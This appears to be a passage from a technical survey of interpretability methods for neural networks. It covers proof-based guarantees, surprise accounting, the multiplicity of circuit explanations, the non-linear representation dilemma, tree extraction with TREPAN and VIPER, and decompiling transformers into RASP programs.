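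Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplied its attention weight by about 3.4, and the network then copied the number that received the most attention.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this account, and estimated each proof's length by the arithmetic operations needed to carry it out:

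| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof has far fewer cases to check because any of these networks that answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also answer correctly on related sequences with four. The shortest proofs avoid even those checks by using approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the account leaves out.

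The guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on how the proof handles what the simple account leaves out. When two quantities depend on the same input, a crude proof takes the worst value of each, even if no input produces both. Gross and colleagues moved the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst case, which raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length. They also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple account more closely, so the measure reflects faithfulness as well as brevity.

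The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A product of several matrices determines the attention, and a simple approximation of each matrix has only a small error. In the network these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody has a short argument for why. Without one, a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. Deeper networks have more places where such errors can build up, so it is unclear how far the method can scale.

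### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Proving that something lacks structure is hard throughout mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that assume there is no structure until someone points some out. ARC produced one for the largest-number networks, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees, but a newly discovered pattern could overturn them.

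ARC scores such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the choices that the explanation takes as given, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss and adds one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

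One clue is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), for a total of 107.25 bits. Another clue, the arrangement of the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit, takes 15 more bits but lowers the total only slightly, to 107.17. It becomes useful when combined with a third pattern, that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This takes 7 more bits and shows that the second half computes the exact opposite of the first. One of the two must be true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

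The two terms in surprise accounting share a unit, so they can be added, unlike proof length and guaranteed accuracy. Under this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises if no other explanation has a lower total. Making estimates of a network's behaviour dependable is a separate problem. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the goal as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling the network's outputs.

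### Simple in which language?

All of these bit counts depend on the choice of language. ARC's count of 1 bit for the OR gate is correct only if the sole alternative is an AND gate. Choosing among all 16 possible two-input gates takes 4 bits.

The loan rule has the same problem. "Earns at least three times the monthly repayments" is one short condition in a language that allows ratios. Many decision trees can only compare one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so they need a series of conditions, such as one for repayments under €500 and another for repayments under €600. Describing the same policy this way takes many more bits.

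One response is to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. But that amount can easily exceed the 86-bit difference between the rule and the smaller tree, and no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) requires an explanation to describe a network's parts well enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, within a chosen tolerance. The best explanation that meets this requirement has the lowest sum of two kinds of complexity. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, the only one that depends on the reader, is how much it takes to relate those parts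 to concepts the reader already has.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the first measure with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection, values they acknowledge are arbitrary. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate but entangled outputs for animal and colour takes 1,824 bits, and removing the unneeded link between them reduces the total to 1,744.

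They have no comparable calculation for interpretation complexity. A shorter representation gives a better explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds to interpretation complexity. A coding scheme that gives shorter codes to representations people find easier to understand would guarantee this, but someone still has to find one. Most progress so far has been on representation complexity, for instance by splitting a network's weights into simpler components or training networks in which most weights are zero.

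### Fewer features, but not always a smaller circuit

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used two copies of GPT-2 small to test an assumption researchers sometimes make, that a network with simpler activations will also have simpler circuits. One copy received further ordinary training and the other received adversarial training, which shifts the vectors for the input words in a direction that worsens the network's predictions and trains it to predict well despite the shift. Both copies still chose the right name in more than 99% of sentences like the one about Mary and John.

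The adversarially trained ("robust") network was simpler by one measure. On the name task, a sparse autoencoder had 1,196 active features for the robust network, 26% fewer than the 1,612 for the standard network. Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 edges in each network by their estimated effect on the task, kept the top ones and set the rest to the values they take when the names in the sentence are swapped. Faithfulness here is the share of the network's normal preference for the right name that the kept edges restore.

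| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard network | Edges, robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust network had fewer features than the standard network. It needed more edges at 70% faithfulness, the same number at 80% and 85%, and far fewer at 90% and 95%. At 95%, the standard network's circuit included about half of that network's edges. Elimadi only counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or above, and in that range the robust network never needed more edges than the standard one. But at 85% the two circuits were the same size, so the difference in feature count didn't predict a difference in circuit size.

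The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust networks that met Elimadi's criteria and in a pair trained on different text, though all were versions of GPT-2 small, with one closely matched task. The edge counts were measured on a coarse grid, so circuits with equal counts may still differ in size, and the ranking used to find them is approximate and may miss smaller circuits. Even so, comparisons at 70% and 95% would have led to opposite conclusions about which network has the simpler circuit, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing how faithful the circuit was required to be.

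## When several simplified models pass the same test

Faithfulness and simplicity rule out many simplified models but can still leave several. Suppose that among last year's applicants, the recently self-employed were exactly the people who attached no payslips. The bank's analyst could then replace the question about self-employment with one about payslips. The new rule would be about as long as the old one and would match the network on the same 980 decisions. But the two rules disagree about an employee who forgets to attach payslips, and the analyst can't tell from past decisions which rule matches the network in that case.

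Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

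The networks learned logical functions of two true-or-false inputs. The main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network that learned it had two inner layers of three units each. An explanation has to give the steps that lead to the answer and identify the units that carry out each step. For XOR, the steps could be checking that at least one input is true and checking that they are not both true.

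Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers on its own, then work out what each of its units computes. In the algorithm-first strategy, they start with a hypothesis about the steps the network follows and use interchange interventions to find units that match those steps, as in the test of whether a network adds a + b before adding c.

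For the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections removed. In the XOR network, 85 circuits got every answer right. The researchers then labelled the units of each of these circuits with logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms. Both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

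A second XOR network of the same size shows how such numbers arise. One of its 59 perfect circuits has four inner units and 24 labellings. The first two units are both most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Whether each unit computes "neither" or "not both" depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between high and low activation. Half of the labellings make the first unit "not both" and the second "neither", and the other half do the reverse.

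Some labellings differ only in a situation that never arises. Two of the 24, for example, agree on the labels for all four inner units. In one, the output is true whenever the third unit is off, while in the other the fourth unit must also be on. They disagree only when both units are off, and no input to the network produces that state.

With the algorithm-first strategy, 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR fitted this second network perfectly, in 12 different ways. Two of the formulas are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They assign opposite labels to the same units, so it is debatable whether they are different explanations. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two units can be treated as computing "at least one".

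Widening the inner layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because in these runs the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Even so, no network had just one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had just one algorithm-first explanation.

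Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

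### Do language models have the same problem?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a selection of GPT-2's edges to choose the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits they report had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every sentence right with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, compared with about 46 for random selections of the same sizes.

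Removing either circuit lowered the network's accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained, so neither was simply a backup for the other. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of edges shared by all of them kept shrinking as more were found. One circuit had only three edges, and for each of those edges the search could find a good alternative circuit without it. However, the search optimises the choice of edges for the task, so some of these circuits may show what a part of GPT-2 can do in isolation, not what it does within the whole network.

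Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of units. In one example, answering the question takes two steps, from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 units with those from a question about the film's main character, which changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and then tested all 4,096 subsets of those units. Across three small language models, replacing the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer alone. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

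### The non-linear representation dilemma

The interchange interventions described so far swap individual units or directions in activation space. Causal abstraction also allows more complicated translations, in which a reversible map φ turns the activations h into new numbers z = φ(h). The researcher swaps some of these numbers between two runs, then uses the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.

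Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets these assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
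4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The network that adds three digits shows roughly why this works. φ can put a + b in one part of z and a full record of the input in the other, because the activations identify the input. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but take the first part from (4, 5, 6), the first part is 9 while the second still records (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can turn it into any activations we like, including some that make the network output 12. The hypothesis predicts 12, but φ has done the addition. The same trick would also confirm the hypothesis that the network adds b + c first.

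The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to identify cases where both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, algorithms that check the pairs separately fitted the network's early layers well and its third layer much worse. With non-linear maps they fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence about where the network checks the pairs disappeared. A non-linear map even reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. An algorithm that only stores the first item stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were still too small.

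The second task, given to Pythia language models, was to choose the right name. A non-linear map achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size tested. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet a complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

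The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. With linear maps, accuracy tracked what the largest Pythia model had learned much more closely, becoming nearly perfect only at the end of training. But the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. Without that assumption, a successful test doesn't show that the network follows the algorithm, and a failed test may mean that the network stores the variables in some other way. There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, but know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

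Philosophers faced a similar problem with physical systems. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early accounts held that a system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest looking to generalisation and prediction to decide which mappings to allow. The name task gives this some support, because the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing on inputs that differ from the training data could therefore help restrict the map.

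Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. In a Pythia model, the researchers found a map under which changing a sentence's subject from "man" to "woman" made a plural verb more likely, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

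A more plausible hypothesis, that a model adds by the standard method, passed for the same reason. Llama 3.1, a larger language model, can add 27 and 64 to get 91, which involves carrying a one. A swap that removed the carry changed the answer to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But deleting the two dimensions involved in the swap lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions. Unlike the dormant unit in the earlier example, both dimensions can be active in ordinary runs, so looking for unusual activity may not reveal the problem.

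### When are two explanations the same?

To count explanations, we need a way to tell whether two of them are really different. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas with opposite labels should count as one explanation.

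Their method tests whether two networks share an interpretation without finding out what it is. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that have no effect on the behaviour. It then measures how closely the activations of one network resemble those of its own variant and those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer of the two only about half of the time. With two comparisons per round, n rounds and s wins for the variants, the score is

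1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 when the variants win half of the comparisons and 0 when they win all of them.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

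The method still requires knowing which parts can be changed safely. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits, so it is still uncertain which circuit is right.

### Does it matter if there are several?

One view is that understanding requires a single explanation. If two accounts place the same step in different units, they can't both describe how the network normally carries it out. An engineer who wants to change that step also needs to know where it is. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest account would solve the problem, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. They also note that requiring a single explanation may be too strict. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

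On a more pragmatic view, having several models is harmless as long as they make the same predictions. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were, and repeated the extraction three times for each group of words. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

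Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement after also varying the method. Mahale asked whether two competent auditors would file compatible descriptions of the same system, as European rules on high-risk AI seem to assume. Mahale searched GPT-2 for circuits for the name task using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted the results into statements in a standard form. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

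These circuits were not interchangeable either. Their answers agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did contain some information, since circuits of the same size gave more consistent statements than random selections of edges. Both studies cover few tasks, but their results are compatible, because repeated runs of one method can yield circuits that do the same job even if different reasonable methods may not.

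A third concern is that models that agree on every tested input may still disagree about changes nobody has tried. The difference between the two loan rules starts to matter when an applicant forgets a payslip or the bank changes its application form. Having several rules to choose from also makes fairwashing easier.

### Certifying agreement about untried changes

To make sure that the remaining models agree, we don't have to find out which one is right. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidates that fit the observations and proceed as follows:

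1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

For the bank, the first intervention could be to submit a copy of an employee's application without the payslips. When the procedure stops, all remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention. If the true model was among the candidates at the start, those predictions are correct. The stopping rule depends only on the candidates, so an auditor can check whether it is met without knowing the true model.

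Observations alone, however many there are, can't guarantee accurate predictions about interventions. If two candidates fit all the data but disagree about an intervention, no single prediction can match both. In the worst case, the expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between any two candidates.

Khanzadeh and colleagues use images of three handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit; otherwise it selects the third. The network has to determine whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use colour instead of shape. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but gave the wrong answer for 26% of edits to a single digit because they had learned to use the colours.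 When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this error rate fell to 3%.

The researchers then audited 18 networks, built so that a single unit represented what the network had detected about each digit. Certifying the effect of limited colour changes to an image, within a tolerance of 0.05 in the output probability, took 13.6 interventions on average. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct. But each certificate covers only one image and only changes within the chosen limit.

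The method can also fail without warning. In three of the networks, a separate component read the pointer digit, and the unit that every candidate relied on had no effect. Certificates for changes to the image were still correct. But when the auditor could also set that unit directly and the cost limit was higher, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. This happened because the method tries only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all predicted the same effect for that unit. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates.

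## Extracting rules and programs from a trained network

In the loan example, an analyst came up with the simplified model by reading files. Extraction methods produce one automatically. The oldest methods fit a surrogate, often a decision tree, to the network's outputs without looking inside the network. A method from 2026 instead rewrites a transformer's weights as a short program.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

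A decision tree is a set of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The standard way to build one is to find the question that best separates the classes, divide the examples by their answers, and repeat this in each group. The groups keep shrinking, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few examples.

When the aim is to imitate a network, this problem goes away, because the network can label any number of invented examples. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this idea in 1996 in a method called TREPAN. For the bank's network, it would work like this:

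1. The network labels last year's 1,000 applications with its own decisions.
2. TREPAN picks the end point of the tree where another question could add the most agreement. The score is the share of inputs that arrive there, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. An end point with 20% of applications and 10% disagreement scores 0.02. One with 5% of applications and 30% disagreement scores 0.015, so it has to wait.
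3. If fewer than 1,000 examples have arrived there, TREPAN invents more. It draws each feature at random from the range of values in the data, keeps to the answers that lead to this point, and asks the network for a decision.
4. It finds the best single question, then tries to extend it to the form "at least m of these n conditions", for instance at least two of sufficient income, punctual payment and a permanent job.
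5. An end point becomes final when TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same decision. The tree stops growing at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four datasets, with these percentages on new examples:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
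| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. However, *Faithful to What?* reports several cases in which surrogates that agreed closely with a network did worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

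TREPAN's trees were also small, with about 9 to 12 questions on average. On protein-coding DNA, the standard method needed 155 questions and TREPAN needed 10, though those 10 contained 36 conditions. A weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, and then use one of its 15 questions to match the network's decisions about such unrealistic applicants.

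### Trees for games and robots

A loan decision does not affect which application arrives next. In a game, each move shapes the positions that follow, so a tree that imitates a game-playing network can make one mistake and end up in a situation its training examples never covered. Some mistakes also cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with both problems in a method called VIPER. It turns a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state, into a decision tree:

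1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. Each state gets a weight, which is the reward the network expects if it plays on as usual minus the reward it expects if it first takes the worst available action.
3. VIPER draws a sample of states in proportion to their weights and trains a tree on it.
4. The tree plays, and VIPER adds the states it reaches to the data, along with the actions the network would have chosen there.
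5. VIPER repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the tree that performs best.

An earlier method, DAGGER, also let the imitator play and collected corrections, but it weighted all states equally. Bastani and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In one version of their example, a player starts at 0 in a row of squares numbered −10 to 10, with a reward of 33 just below square −9 and a reward of 32.5 on square 10. The network walks left and turns down at −9. A policy of always going left agrees with the network on every square except −9, where it misses the turn, so it earns nothing. Always going right earns 32.5 but disagrees with the network almost everywhere, so output agreement would rank it below the policy that earns nothing.

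On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because they are easier to verify. In a simplified version of the game, their 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but an automated solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. They added one question to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, and the researchers could not tell whether it made others, so neither the error nor the proof applies to the network.

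Later work has mostly tried to make such trees smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the deep ones. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree and then prunes the tree in explicit steps. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several players at once.

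Language models can now build surrogates too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical models, typically taking 16 minutes and using a calculator tool 12 times. Its surrogates differed from the models' predictions by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. The language model's surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, where the difference was 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest.

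Some surrogates match the original on every possible input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to merge a model made of many decision trees into a single tree that always gives the same answer. They also proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to such a model is NP-hard.

Even perfect output agreement does not show that an extracted model works the same way as the network, as the true-or-false network showed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that on four classification benchmarks, language models with similar predictions, and even similar inner representations, could differ sharply in what caused their answers. If researchers have trained a network to follow a known tree, they can check whether extraction recovers that tree, but ordinary networks have no known mechanism to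 check against.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Theorists have used it to work out what transformers can compute. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) asked whether trained transformers contain short programs of this kind. They defined a dialect, D-RASP, and a method for translating a network into it.

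A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position in the text, `token` records which token is there and `pos` records the position's number. Four operations do the rest:

- `select` compares positions. It takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and gives position i's interest in position s the score q(i)ᵀ A k(s). If the variables hold tokens, A has one entry for every pair of tokens. The shorthand `k==q` means a matrix that gives a high score only when key and query are equal. The resulting table of scores is a selector.
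- `aggregate` turns a selector's scores into weights that add up to 1 over the current and earlier positions, then takes the weighted average of another variable. With equal weights and the variable `token`, the result is the share of each token so far.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token. The program adds up all such scores to make its prediction.

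A three-line program finds the most frequent character in a string. It aggregates `token` with equal weights, projects the resulting shares onto the output, and predicts the character with the highest score.

### An exact program with 16 million lines

The translation depends on a rescaling step in transformers called layer normalisation. Before an attention or MLP part reads the residual stream, this step subtracts the mean of the vector x and divides by its standard deviation σ:

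(x − mean) / σ × γ + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers. Because σ changes with the input, the step is not linear. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a fixed factor:

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement leaves a GPT-2-style transformer's behaviour unchanged, then a D-RASP program that can be computed from the transformer's weights has exactly the same outputs.

The proof follows the stream upwards through the layers. At the bottom, the stream is E·token + P·pos, where the matrices E and P convert tokens and positions into the network's vectors. An attention head with weight matrices Q and K scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors:

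(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos)

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a `select` line. The matrix for the first term, EᵀQᵀKE, has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another without interpreting the network's vectors. The head's output is a weighted average of tokens and positions, which becomes two `aggregate` lines. The MLP becomes an `element_wise_op`. The stream is still a sum of variables multiplied by matrices, so the same steps work for the next layer. Dividing by σ would prevent this, because σ depends on all the terms at once.

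The program grows very quickly with depth. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number. Over four layers, the 2 starting variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each head compares every pair of the 2,000 variables it receives, which takes 4 million `select` lines per head. The full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network with four heads per layer, even if the network only finds the most frequent character.

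### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They begin by pruning connections between whole heads and MLPs, continue with the individual paths through what remains, and finish with single `select` lines. Every connection has an adjustable gate. When a gate closes, a constant replaces whatever passed through the connection, which is a form of ablation. Training adjusts the gates and the constants to minimise

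KL divergence from the original network + λ × number of connections kept.

A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the network less well. For the most frequent character, pruning reduced both the 56 lines and the 16 million lines to three.

The next step is to replace the learned matrices and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a prepared library. Examples are `k==q`, "the position just before this one", and a function that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The method accepts a primitive if the program still matches the network well enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. The researchers had to interpret the remaining operations from plots of their entries or of their inputs and outputs.

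Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. This is a strict form of output agreement, because if the two differ on one token of a copied 100-token string, the whole string is a mismatch. Decompilation succeeds if some program reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense, and they report the shortest such program.

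Unlike a surrogate, the program consists of pieces of the network, and the ablations show that those pieces are nearly sufficient. But the method retrains the split MLPs and trains any leftover matrices on the task to make them sparse, stopping if the match drops too far. This could improve the program's performance on the task without making it a more accurate account of the network. Interchange interventions on the program's variables would be a stronger test.

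### A program for copying, line by line

One network learned to copy a list of numbers with no repeats. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it should write 14, 23, 6, 9 and then an end marker. The extracted program, without its special cases for markers, works as follows. Suppose the network has just written 23.

1. `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q−1))`. Every position selects the one just before it.
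2. `a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)`. Every position now records the previous token. At the 6 in the original list, `a1` is 23.
3. `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))`. The current position, which holds 23, looks for a position where `a1` is 23, and finds the 6.
4. `a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)`. It fetches the token at that position, so `a2` is 6.
5. `logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))`. The number 6 gets a high score.
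6. `logits2 = project(op=bias)`. The end marker always gets a small bonus, which is enough to win only when no number has a high score.
7. `prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)`. The scores become probabilities, and the network writes 6.

At the separator, a special case in line 3 makes the program fetch the first number. This is the same procedure that continues "Aunt" with "Sally", and theorists had already proposed it for this task. Repeats cause trouble because if 23 appeared twice in the list, line 3 would find two positions and line 4 would average the tokens that follow them.

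Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the string so far. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share equals that of a single bracket. The program can therefore allow another opening bracket whenever the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

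### Which networks could they decompile?

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with at most four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens. The researchers then tested whether each network still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, and measured match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

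| Task | Match after pruning | Match after substituting primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character (one layer) | 98% | 99% |
| Sort a list | 95% | 90% |
| Copy without repeats | 92% | 94% |
| Copy backwards | 96% | 95% |
| Count up from one number to another, first network | 90% | 92% |
| Same task, second network | 94% | 86% |
| Find the majority in three interleaved strings, first network | 92% | 80% |
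| Same task, second network | 97% | 97% |
| Brackets up to four deep | 100% | 99% |

Two of these programs end up below 90%, so for those networks the more readable version would not have passed the threshold by itself.

At least one network generalised to longer inputs on eight of the algorithmic tasks. The three tasks where none did were binary addition, copying strings with repeats, and parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even. In the main comparison, all the networks that generalised on the algorithmic tasks could be decompiled, and none of the others could. For the formal languages, decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the three that did not.

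This fits a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) provides separate evidence. Networks trained on languages expressible in C-RASP, a related dialect, stayed accurate beyond their training lengths, while accuracy on other languages fell steadily.

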